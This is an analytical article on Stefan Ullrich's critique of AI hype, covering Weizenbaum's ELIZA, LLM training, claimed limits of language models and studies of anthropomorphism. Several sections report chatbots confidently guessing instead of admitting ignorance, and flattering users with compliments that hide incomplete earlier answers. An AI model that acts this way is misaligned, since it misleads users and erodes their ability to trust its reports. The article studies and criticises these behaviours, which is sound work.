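# Stefan Ullrich's critique of AI hype, chatbots and large language models

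## Who Stefan Ullrich is and what he takes from Joseph Weizenbaum

Stefan Ullrich is a German computer scientist and philosopher who studies how information technology affects public reasoning. He argues that the trouble with chatbots such as ChatGPT lies more in what people believe about them, and in who profits from that belief, than in the machines themselves. He works in the tradition of Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), the Berlin-born computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s and later became a fierce critic of his own field.

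*Critical AI Literacy for the Common Good* (Ullrich and Messerschmidt, 2024) states this view most fully. Ullrich wrote it with Reinhard Messerschmidt, a social scientist with a doctorate in philosophy who works on ethics and technology assessment. They grant that practical services and easy instructions explain much of the enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI). But they attribute AI hype, meaning claims and expectations that go beyond what the systems can be shown to do, to a "collective delusion" that more is going on than a technical account can cover. They add that neither politicians nor businesses have an incentive to correct the delusion, since fear of AI and euphoria about it both bring in investment and votes.

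### From Humboldt University to the environment ministry

Ullrich studied computer science and philosophy at Humboldt University of Berlin from 2000 to 2009. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, a CV from his years as a research group leader, lists a philosophy thesis on "What is information?" and a computer science thesis on One Laptop per Child, a project to supply schoolchildren in poorer countries with cheap computers. The second thesis dealt with the project's constructionism, the theory that people learn best by building things. Ullrich still held this idea fifteen years later, when he and Messerschmidt recommended "learning by making" as the best way to teach people about AI.

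From 2009 to 2013, Ullrich worked in Wolfgang Coy's group at Humboldt, Informatics in Education and Society. Weizenbaum had taken part in a workshop of the group in January 2003, when Ullrich was a student at the university. Ullrich and Messerschmidt open their paper with a remark Weizenbaum made that day. He said that people once had to understand a problem deeply before they could enter it into a computer, but now they turn to computers precisely when they have not understood it.

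Coy also supervised Ullrich's dissertation, together with the sociologist Volker Grassmuck and the computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski. Ullrich completed it in 2017, after two years in a Humboldt research cluster on images and knowledge. Its subject is the technical foundations of what Immanuel Kant called the public use of reason, in which people put their arguments before a reading public that can test them. Kant's contemporaries did this in salons, coffee houses and printed journals. Ullrich asks what replaces these when computers store, sort and deliver most of what people read. He takes up the same question in a later project on whether mass media still exist or have given way to individual feeds.

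In 2018 he joined the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre funded by the federal research ministry to study the networked society. He led its group on responsibility and the internet of things until 14 September 2022. During those years he also started the Turing Bus, a travelling project that taught school students central ideas of computer science and encouraged them to form and voice political opinions about those ideas.

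Ullrich has also held unpaid posts in the profession. According to his CV, he was spokesperson of the German Informatics Society's specialist group on informatics and ethics from 2011 to 2019. The main text of the Weizenbaum Institute's later page, also titled *Dr. Stefan Ullrich*, describes him as deputy spokesperson, although a probably outdated entry further down still lists him as spokesperson since January 2011. He is an active member of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, which campaigns against mass surveillance and cyberwarfare and names its awards after Weizenbaum. Ullrich and Messerschmidt disclose in a note to the 2024 paper that they are members of both organisations. This is relevant because the paper names both among the bodies that inform the public well about technology.

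His current job is harder to establish because most profiles are undated. According to his Weizenbaum Institute profile, he has been an associate researcher there since January 2022 and has temporarily filled the chair of media aesthetics and media technology at Leuphana University in Lüneburg since 2023. While at Leuphana, he suspended his work at the KI-Ideenwerkstatt für Umweltschutz ("AI ideas workshop for environmental protection"), a lab that the non-profit company ZUG runs for the federal environment ministry. The profile lists a June 2023 conference as upcoming, so its text probably dates from the first half of that year. An undated Prototype Fund profile describes him as a consultant to the KI-Ideenwerkstatt and doesn't mention Leuphana. He signed the joint paper in July 2024, with the Weizenbaum Institute and the German Informatics Society listed as his affiliations. The most recent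 dated job description, in the Creative Bureaucracy Festival's *Stefan Ullrich* (2025), lists him as in charge of digital education and science communication at the KI-Ideenwerkstatt, so he had evidently returned there by then.

### Publications and talks

Before ChatGPT, Ullrich wrote mostly about ethics, data and automated decisions. He edited *Per Anhalter durch die Turing-Galaxis* (2012), a title that plays on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and wrote the book *Boulevard Digital* (2020) and chapters on moral machines and on algorithms and data. His liking for puns also shows elsewhere. Humboldt University of Berlin's *Stefan Ullrich* credits him with the column "Gewissensbits" in the journal *Informatik Spektrum*, which turns the German word for pangs of conscience into bits, and a 2014 article of his combines "maturity" and "weariness" in a single word. He had also written about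 chatbots before they became popular. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's *(Un)ergründlich*, a collection on AI and social order, includes "Chatting with Mitsuku", a chapter by Ullrich and Diana Serbanescu named after a chatbot older than ChatGPT.

His collaboration with Messerschmidt probably predates ChatGPT too. In an essay for *Social Europe*, an online magazine, Messerschmidt and Ullrich argued that people can use AI to help create a digital society for the common good once they recognise that "the human was never outside" it. The author note lists Ullrich as a group leader at the Weizenbaum Institute, a post he left about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the note was current, he and Messerschmidt were already emphasising the people behind AI when the hype began.

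The *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society* published Ullrich and Messerschmidt's paper on 16 July 2024, but much of the material is older. They put their test questions to ChatGPT in December 2022 and again in February 2024. In a note, they remark that critical articles about AI go out of date quickly and that their own first draft was more than a year old. The "Ullrich (2022)" cited in the text is André Ullrich, a different researcher.

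Ullrich speaks to civil servants, environmental groups and other computer scientists. In 2018 he gave a talk called "Calculemus", named after Leibniz's proposal that people settle disputes by calculating, and in 2025 he appeared at the Creative Bureaucracy Festival. He sits on the board of Bits & Bäume ("bits and trees"), a conference on digital technology and sustainability. In 2026 he gave the keynote at a Berlin discussion of AI, convenience and dependency, which the Ecologic Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises.

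### ELIZA and the people who used it

Weizenbaum fled with his Jewish family from Nazi Germany to the United States in the 1930s. In the 1950s he helped develop the first computer system for processing cheques automatically, and in the 1960s he worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He presented ELIZA in 1966. Ullrich and Messerschmidt point out that he meant it as an example of how people might interact with a computer in ordinary language instead of machine code.

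Users typed on an electric typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed back. Its behaviour depended on a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI researchers of the time tried to write down explicit rules for thinking but could not write enough of them to cover everyday life. Imitating a therapist was a clever way around this problem, because a therapist who only asks questions needs to know very little about the world.

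Suppose a user types "I am worried about my exam." The program scans the sentence for words on its list and finds the keyword "I am". The rule for that keyword keeps the words that follow, changes "my" to "your", and attaches the result to a ready-made opening to produce the reply "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If the user then mentions their mother, the keyword "mother" can trigger a stored question about the family. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on." It does all this without using any knowledge of exams, mothers or worry.

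In *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, Christiane Floyd (2023) describes three reactions to DOCTOR that shocked Weizenbaum. Practising psychotherapists believed that an improved version could automate psychotherapy. Users told the program their secrets and credited it with human qualities. Many people also saw it as a basis for computers to understand natural language as a whole. Floyd, a computer scientist who became friends with Weizenbaum at Stanford in the early 1970s, had watched trusting users of DOCTOR herself, so her account does not rest only on his later retellings.

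The second of these reactions is now called the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it answers in ordinary language. It is a case of anthropomorphism, the habit of describing or treating a machine as if it had human traits such as intention or remorse. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, probably nobody thought ELIZA was actually an intelligent being, but Weizenbaum reported that many users apparently felt understood by it.

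The therapists' proposal angered Weizenbaum most. He thought it disrespectful to refer people in need of help to a computer, and he suspected that those who humanise computers will end up dehumanising people. If a machine can stand in for a therapist, therapists and machines become competitors, and people begin to measure themselves by what machines do well. He objected for the same reason when colleagues compared a program's progress to a child's or called the brain a "meat machine". His objection drew on his own history. He recalled that the Nazis had made mass murder seem legitimate by portraying Jews as vermin, and he feared that the machine metaphor could also weaken respect for human life.

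### The sentence with the name changed

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he writes that the response to ELIZA had shown him the "enormously exaggerated attributions an even well-educated audience is capable of making" to a technology it does not understand. Ullrich and Messerschmidt quote the sentence near the end of their paper, replace ELIZA with ChatGPT, and say it remains true.

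Ullrich had been recommending the book for some time. For the centenary of Weizenbaum's birth, he and the computer scientist Andrea Knaut edited a special section of FIfF's journal. Their introduction begins with a fictional dialogue in which bots, including ELIZA, try to write the editorial and fail. In a passage from the introduction quoted in FIfF-Kommunikation's *100 Jahre Joseph Weizenbaum* (2022), they call the book required reading for everyone who designs, builds, runs or uses IT systems, because it explains the theory of computation clearly and argues against a society that lets calculation replace human judgment. Ullrich had already expressed that worry in the title of a 2017 chapter, "Ausrechnen statt entscheiden" ("Calculating instead of deciding").

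Ullrich also follows Weizenbaum in directing his criticism at society. Weizenbaum used to say that he was a critic of society, not of computers, because computers can do nothing with criticism. Ullrich and Messerschmidt stress that Weizenbaum became a critic because of how people behaved around the technology, not because of the technology itself. In a project description from 2022 and 2023, Ullrich calls AI "the Rorschach test of our time", an inkblot in which people see their own wishes and worries.

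Ullrich also takes his remedy from Weizenbaum. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum invited readers to look at ELIZA's inner workings. Once they did, he said, the "magic crumbles away" and an experienced observer would feel able to write the program. Ullrich hopes his teaching will have the same effect. He and Messerschmidt consider the processes behind AI "relatively straightforward" and want as many people as possible to learn how the systems work.

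Floyd shares their admiration for Weizenbaum but doubts that his remedy still works. ELIZA always gave the same reply to the same input, and specialists could explain why. ChatGPT rests on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Nobody could write such a program alone, and even the most experienced observer cannot predict its answer to a given question. They disagree partly about what counts as understanding. A layperson can learn in an afternoon roughly how a language model is made, which is what Ullrich and Messerschmidt have in mind, and still be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another. Also, if the users who felt understood by ELIZA already knew that it was only a program, learning more about its rules might not have changed how they felt.

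Ullrich is also a more hopeful critic than Weizenbaum, who thought that faith in technology keeps people from seeing how often technology makes social problems worse. Ullrich and Messerschmidt agree that AI does not solve pressing social questions, and they think most of it uses far too much energy. But they believe that people who use AI purposefully and critically can ask better questions with it, and that it could become a useful tool for the common good, above all in environmental work. Ullrich's job at the KI-Ideenwerkstatt largely depends on that belief.

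Ullrich and Messerschmidt offer the sentence with the new name as an observation and do not measure what ChatGPT's users believe. The part about the audience is easy to accept, since few users could explain how ChatGPT works. The word "exaggerated" needs more support. Weizenbaum could use it with confidence because he had written ELIZA and knew it contained only keywords and rules. Nobody can tell how far the public exaggerates a large language model's abilities without first establishing what those abilities are.

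## What he says language models can and cannot do

Ullrich and Messerschmidt explain what a chatbot is by building an imaginary one out of fairy tales. The example takes up less than a page of their 2024 paper, but it is enough for a reader to understand the main steps companies follow to make systems like ChatGPT. Most of their claims about what such systems cannot do are single sentences elsewhere in the paper. Some were already doubtful when the paper appeared, while others still hold at the end of 2026.

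### The fairy-tale model

In the example, the developers collect every storybook from every library in a country and train a program to guess the next word, a stage called pre-training. After "Once upon", the program should produce "a time". As Beckstein (2023) explains in lecture slides, the model takes any text so far and calculates the probability of each possible next word. The training program then looks up the word that actually follows in the book and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word a little more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word. If the next word is "defeat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the error is about 0.5. With a probability of 0.02, the error would be about 3.9.

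Ullrich and Messerschmidt say that a model needs several billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to give satisfactory results, and that this is the right order of magnitude for current systems. That figure was already too low when they wrote. *LLaMA* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), which they discuss on the next page, reports training its largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The model in the example continues "Once upon a time there was a knight who wanted to" with "defeat a dragon", as most storybooks would. Ullrich and Messerschmidt mark this as wrong, joking that dragons are an endangered species, so the correct continuation is "save the dragon". This is correct because the people building the system want it, even though nothing in the storybooks makes it so. Ullrich and Messerschmidt therefore put "wrong" in quotation marks and explain it as an undesirable result. Beckstein lists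 the same difficulty among the basic problems of trained systems: developers only partly know what the "right" behaviour would be.

The paper puts this correction at the wrong stage, though. Pre-training only compares the model's prediction with the next word in the book, so "defeat" would count as correct and training would make it more likely. Developers who want the dragon saved must either change the books or correct the model after pre-training.

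The next step is fine-tuning. People write thousands of sample prompts with good responses, and the model continues its next-word training on this much smaller collection. It becomes more likely to answer a question and less likely to follow it with more questions, as a page of exam questions would. At this stage, the developers could add a few hundred dialogues in which knights rescue dragons.

The model then produces several responses to the same prompt, and people rank them. Because this is slow, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the rankings by giving each response a score. In the most common method, the predicted probability that raters prefer a response with score a to one with score b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). If "save the dragon" scores 2 and "defeat the dragon" scores 0, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the first about 88% of the time.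 The developers have the language model write many responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce more like the ones that score well. The finished chatbot may then apply the raters' preference for kindness to griffins as well, although nobody ranked a story about one.

Ullrich and Messerschmidt describe the ranking as part of a third phase, in which the user enters a prompt and receives an answer. People do the ranking during training, but this description makes it sound as if they judge responses while the user waits. When a user asks a question, the finished model generates its answer piece by piece, without human ranking. Chatbots do sometimes show two answers and ask the user which is better, but companies use that choice to train later versions.

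The lesson about the knight still holds after these corrections, and it applies to facts too. The paper describes ChatGPT's output as optimised to sound plausible and to please people, above all those who selected the training texts. That description should also include the raters. A rater who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a fluent wrong response to "I don't know", and the reward model will reproduce that preference. Since the paper appeared, developers have relied more on training in which people still choose the tasks but a program checks the answers, by verifying a calculation or running the model's code.

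Ullrich and Messerschmidt's account of image generators needs more correction. They write that a system asked for a raven on a tree generates thousands of images until another AI system classifies one of them as "raven on a tree". Stable Diffusion, which they name alongside ChatGPT as shaping the debate, works differently. Its developers added random noise to captioned pictures and trained a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates what to remove, given the words "raven on a tree", and the program subtracts part of it and repeats the step, typically a few dozen times. Each starting pattern leads to one picture. Ullrich and Messerschmidt come closer when they describe an image full of colourful blobs that the system manipulates until a pattern appears, but no second system decides when to stop. Their account makes the result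 look like luck, but a network that can turn noise into a raven must have learned a good deal about what ravens look like.

### Not yet, not in principle, not at all

Ullrich and Messerschmidt call machine learning an "incredibly powerful tool" for fields from the natural sciences to the arts, and they expect language models to change administrative, creative and analytical work. They insist that the technology complements older tools rather than replacing them, since people must still be able to read to judge what a model has written. Elsewhere they describe the results of AI as rather sobering, "at least for experts who do not receive funding".

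Towards the end of the paper, they ask readers to distinguish between tasks that machines cannot yet do, tasks that no machine could ever do, and tasks that nobody should hand to a machine. They introduce this distinction with the example of chess. Wolfgang von Kempelen's eighteenth-century chess automaton was a hoax with a person hidden inside, but two centuries later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They say stories like this encourage researchers to believe that whatever fails today will succeed in ten or a hundred years.

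The distinction is useful, and they could have applied it to their own claims. Several of the limits they present as matters of principle have turned out to be limits of the systems they knew. But no benchmark result can answer questions about what a machine should not do. Weizenbaum's objection to ELIZA as a therapist, for example, did not depend on the program being a bad one.

### Correlations and causes

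Ullrich and Messerschmidt write that machine learning, because of its design, "cannot find causalities, only correlations". As they describe it, training rewards a model for predicting outputs from inputs, and a correlation can be as useful for this as a cause. For example, cocks crow before sunrise. A program with only records of crowing and sunrise can predict one from the other, but the records do not show that the sun would still rise if the cock were silenced. A human statistician with the same records would also need outside knowledge or an experiment to work that out.

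Today's language models have some access to both. Their training texts contain many causal statements by people who did the experiments. And when developers let a model run a program, change a line and run it again, the model receives the results of its own interventions. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trying what each action does and what the goal is. When the test came out, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve all of its environments and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored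 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

These games are small and orderly, and a high score in them does not mean a model could work out from hospital records whether a drug helps. But "cannot find" is too strong for systems that can try things out. The claim is true of learning from passive records alone, where it applies to every method, including human ones.

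### Repairs and old data

Ullrich and Messerschmidt also contrast machine learning with ordinary software. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and releasing a patch, but a trained model has no such lines because its behaviour comes from all its parameters together. For a faulty model, they say, "there is no patch". Its owners can retrain it, which will cause new errors, or filter its inputs and outputs. Filtering requires either click workers, who do unpleasant work under questionable conditions, or another model, which needs a further model to validate it, an endless regress the paper calls "turtles all the way down".

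Their own fairy-tale model is evidence against the strict version of this claim, because a few hundred new dialogues can turn a dragon-slaying model into a dragon-saving one without repeating the pre-training. Companies now routinely make such changes after a model's main training. They can also alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing its parameters, by editing the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. The authors found that ChatGPT answered their questions about sustainability differently in February 2024 than in December 2022, and they attributed changes of this kind partly to an overlay of human feedback and "guardrails".

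A weaker form of the "no patch" claim holds. Developers still cannot fix one fault in a model and know that nothing else has changed. A patch to ordinary software can break things too, but the programmer can read exactly what changed. After changing a model, developers have to test it again, and they will only find the problems they thought to test for.

Ullrich and Messerschmidt's claim about old data has held up less well. Their example is Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023. Almost two-thirds of its training data came from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, and its Wikipedia articles dated from the summer of 2022. They say training takes almost half a year, whereas Touvron and colleagues report about 21 days for their largest model and about five months for the whole project. Either way, a model is already out of date when it is released. Ullrich and Messerschmidt also claim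 that even if someone could crawl the entire internet in real time, the finished system could not react correctly to current circumstances.

Chatbots with web search disprove this. When a user asks about yesterday's election, the chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input. The model continues from that text as it would from any other. Its parameters haven't changed, but its answer can include results published this morning. Microsoft added search to its Bing chatbot in February 2023, more than a year before the paper came out.

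The paper's milder point, that outdated views and phrasings in the training texts affect even new systems, still holds. When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on the quality of the pages it finds, and its fluency hides whether those pages are reliable. Gailhofer (2025) warns in *Bessere Spielregeln für digitale Berater*, a policy brief on chatbots and environmental policy, that language models convey false or distorted information just as eloquently as well-established evidence.

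The same passage has a footnote on how quickly critical articles about AI become outdated, which could have supported a more cautious conclusion. Duden's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache*, a book on AI and language from the same year, warns against claiming that language models will "never" have a particular linguistic ability.

### The dead end

In the paper, Ullrich and Messerschmidt claim that the current AI paradigm "has been at a dead end for years". They base this on a 2018 text by Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They argue that more data will not remove a model's errors and unintended discrimination. Like Marcus, they also say that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, whereas language and its contexts keep changing. Even a model trained on the whole internet would therefore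 have the same structural problem.

This has failed as a forecast of what the approach could achieve. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

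That proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports separate checks on all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

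Lean also answers the problem of the turtles. Its core is an ordinary program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so nobody needs another neural network to validate a proof, however unreliable the model that wrote it. This works only for questions that people can state formally. A proof checker cannot tell, for example, whether a chatbot has correctly summarised the energy use of a data centre. Even with Lean, people decided what would count as success, because they first had to write and vet the statement of the hypothesis.

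A certified proof does not bring understanding. Rubinstein has been preparing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Weizenbaum remarked that people turn to computers when they have not understood a problem. That fits this situation fairly well, although here the computer's answer is correct and people are now studying it.

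Marcus's defenders could reply that these are not the systems he criticised. A language model that works with a proof checker combines deep learning with formal rules, and Marcus has long called for such hybrids. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training on checkable tasks and using tools, not just from more text. This may support the narrow claim that more text alone is not enough, but it does not support the claim about the whole paradigm, since the systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that are first trained to predict the next word.

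Ullrich and Messerschmidt cite another finding that could seem to support the dead end. Some researchers had reported that language models suddenly gain new abilities once they reach a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time. If the digits are independent, the whole answer will be right about 3% of the time. If the model improves to 90% per digit, that rises to about 59%. A graph of complete answers can therefore show a sudden jump even when accuracy per digit improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models, where the jumps largely disappeared once they gave partial credit.

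This point is about measurement, and the paper uses it mainly to explain why the evaluation of AI deserves little trust. It does not support the dead-end claim, because if the underlying skill grows steadily with the size of the model, larger models should keep improving.

### Guessing

The paper's criticism of reliability has held up best. Ullrich and Messerschmidt complain that language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, and that their results are not dependable. The best models of late 2026 still do this, some very often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its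 October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero but be useless. Still, the model that scored 100% on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3 guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer, so skill at one kind of task is a poor guide to whether a user can trust a plain factual statement.

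The spread between 4% and 59% also suggests that the fault depends partly on how developers train and test models. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Developers can probably reduce guessing a great deal by rewarding abstention, which is another reason to doubt a strict reading of "no patch", although none of the four models had stopped guessing altogether.

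### Simpler methods

Ullrich and Messerschmidt write that decision trees and plain statistics often match or outperform deep neural networks with much less effort. They say this while discussing when AI justifies its use of energy and labour, not as a claim about the limits of language models. They want anyone who uses a large system to show what it adds.

For tables of measurements, which environmental agencies often have, good evidence supported them. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux, 2022) compared methods built from decision trees with deep learning on 45 datasets and found that the tree methods were still ahead on medium-sized tables. That lead has since narrowed. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Noah Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presented a neural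 network that beat the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. An agency that wants to predict tomorrow's river level from rainfall should therefore try both, and it may still find that the decision tree is good enough and far cheaper to run. A decision tree will not help an agency that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about flooding.

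## How hype and humanlike language mislead people

Ullrich and Messerschmidt argue that people overrate AI for several connected reasons. Researchers describe programs with words like "learning" and "understanding", which suggest a mind. Chatbots strengthen that impression by conversing, and users come to trust answers they cannot check. Companies, politicians and grant applicants benefit when AI seems mysterious, so they have little reason to speak more plainly. Ullrich and Messerschmidt do not present the argument in this order, and they borrow much of it from other critics. Researchers have since tested several of its steps, with mixed results.

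### Words borrowed from people

Rainer Rehak, another computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute, makes the case against humanlike vocabulary in *The Language Labyrinth* (2021). He does not mind specialists using "learning" among themselves, just as physicists have their own meaning for "work". He objects when journalists, press officers and grant applicants pass the word on to people who know only its everyday meaning. Human learning involves motives and teachers, and a person may get bored and stop, whereas a neural network "learns" only in the sense that a program adjusts its parameters, which Rehak would call changing a configuration.

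Rehak gives the example of a Tesla driver in California who switched on "Autopilot" in 2018 and stopped watching the road, and whose car then hit a parked police car. Autopilot was a bundle of aids such as lane keeping and cruise control. Rehak thinks very few drivers would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". He fears the same mistake in public offices, where officials who believe that a program "understands" a case may let it settle claims for social benefits, leaving nobody clearly responsible for the result.

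Rehak suggests using "detection" instead of "recognition", "calculation" instead of "decision" and "automated" instead of "intelligent". He would drop "agency" and "autonomy". He admits that many of the terms are too well established to replace, so he asks for care mainly in journalism, political hearings and interdisciplinary work. Ullrich was making similar corrections before Rehak's chapter came out. In the chapter on the chatbot Mitsuku in the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT collection, he and Diana Serbanescu put "decides" in quotation marks when they describe software that sorts the points of a picture into tree and sky. The software only measures a colour. They would prefer it to report how uncertain the result is instead of giving a flat "blue" or "green".

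Plain words can mislead too. To show how little artificial networks resemble brains, Rehak writes that they have hundreds or thousands of neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, had 175 billion parameters. A reader who thought such a program was only "changing a configuration" would have expected far too little of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended talk of beliefs and goals wherever it predicts behaviour well. For example, the quickest way to anticipate a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win. "Autopilot" fails this test because it led drivers to expect the wrong thing. Ullrich and Messerschmidt prefer to call a model's false statements "confabulation", which is as human a word as "hallucination" but describes the error better. The term comes from the study of patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented stories.

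The best direct test of whether such words raise trust found little effect. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. Some read humanlike wording and others read neutral wording. Overall, the humanlike wording did not make people more likely to trust the products, and the kind of product seemed to matter more. The participants only read short descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about officials who have heard for years that machines understand, but the claim about vocabulary alone still looks like the weakest part of the argument.

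### The conversation

Conversing with a chatbot probably misleads people more than humanlike vocabulary does. When Ullrich and Serbanescu asked the chatbot Mitsuku in May 2019 how powerful it was, it answered "Very strong and powerful." Later it replied that it needed money for a larger computer to hold its brain. They comment that the human always reads the meaning into the output. ELIZA's users did the same when they filled the gaps left by its stock replies. Modern chatbots leave far fewer gaps, so users have fewer chances to notice that they are filling any.

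In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026), Sarah Diefenbach and Daniel Ullrich explain why humanlike language misleads people. (Daniel Ullrich works in Munich and is not Stefan Ullrich.) Someone who speaks eloquently about a subject usually knows something about it, and a friend's voice and face show doubt. A chatbot is just as eloquent when it is wrong. They suggest that designers display how certain each answer is and let the conversation end when there is nothing more to add. Their paper is a commentary rather than an experiment. Their claim that chatbot answers contain no cues about certainty is too strong, since chatbots sometimes express doubt.

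Such expressions can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So the more humanlike phrase made people more careful, which counts against removing all humanlike language from chatbots.

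Seeing a mind in a machine is also less simply linked to trusting it than Ullrich and Messerschmidt suggest. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) asked 410 people what mental capacities a language model has, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with experiences such as emotions tended to take less. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who think a machine has feelings are not the ones most likely to follow it blindly. The greater risk is that people overestimate its competence, which is harder to correct now that models are competent at some things.

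In notes on a newer paper by Inie and colleagues, Glessmer (2026) reports that many studies describe humanlike features as a deliberate strategy to increase trust. She also relays a finding that a humanlike appearance predicts whether people accept and adopt a system, though people can adopt a chatbot and still check what it tells them.

### Ten philosophers and an apology

Ullrich and Messerschmidt tried out chatbots themselves and report that a typical request to ChatGPT for ten important philosophers produced ten men from the Western tradition. When prompted to include women and thinkers from Eastern and indigenous cultures, ChatGPT output an apology ("I do apologize") and a revised list. They ask why the first list was the most plausible one for the system's producers, and why the system "interpreted" a request as an accusation. The word "interpreted" falls short of Rehak's standards,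 and a more technical explanation is that developers had trained the model on polite dialogues, in which an apology often follows a correction.

On 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, Ullrich and Messerschmidt asked it how AI relates to sustainability and whether sustainable AI exists. Its answers focused on what AI can do for the environment and listed virtues such as transparency and accountability, but did not mention the energy and materials that AI consumes. When they asked directly about this consumption, ChatGPT still answered vaguely that it depended on goals, methods and assumptions.

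They repeated the questions on 5 February 2024. ChatGPT now tended to answer with lists of "key aspects to consider", and a line below the input box advised users to check important information. The authors complain that nothing explained how to check it. For comparison, they used Inflection AI's chatbot Pi, which carried a notice telling users not to rely on its information at all. Pi gave more precise answers, with figures that may or may not have been true, but often left out relevant points. When asked about a missing point, it began its reply with a compliment such as "You're absolutely right!" They argue that this hides the fact that the earlier answer was incomplete.

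These trials show that such answers occurred, but not how often, because Ullrich and Messerschmidt don't report how many times they asked each question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later. If ChatGPT mentioned energy in half of its answers on both dates, asking once on each date would wrongly suggest a change half of the time. The philosophers trial is weaker still, because Ullrich and Messerschmidt date it only to "six months ago" in a paper they revised for more than a year.

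Larger studies have confirmed the suspicion about compliments, though. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings therefore has to go against its customers' preferences if it wants the chatbot to flatter them less.

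Ullrich and Messerschmidt draw a more useful lesson from the trials, one that doesn't depend on numbers: what a user puts into the prompt shapes the answer. A user who knows that data centres need electricity can ask about it and get an answer, but one who doesn't will read a fluent answer that leaves it out and not notice the omission.

### What the answers left out

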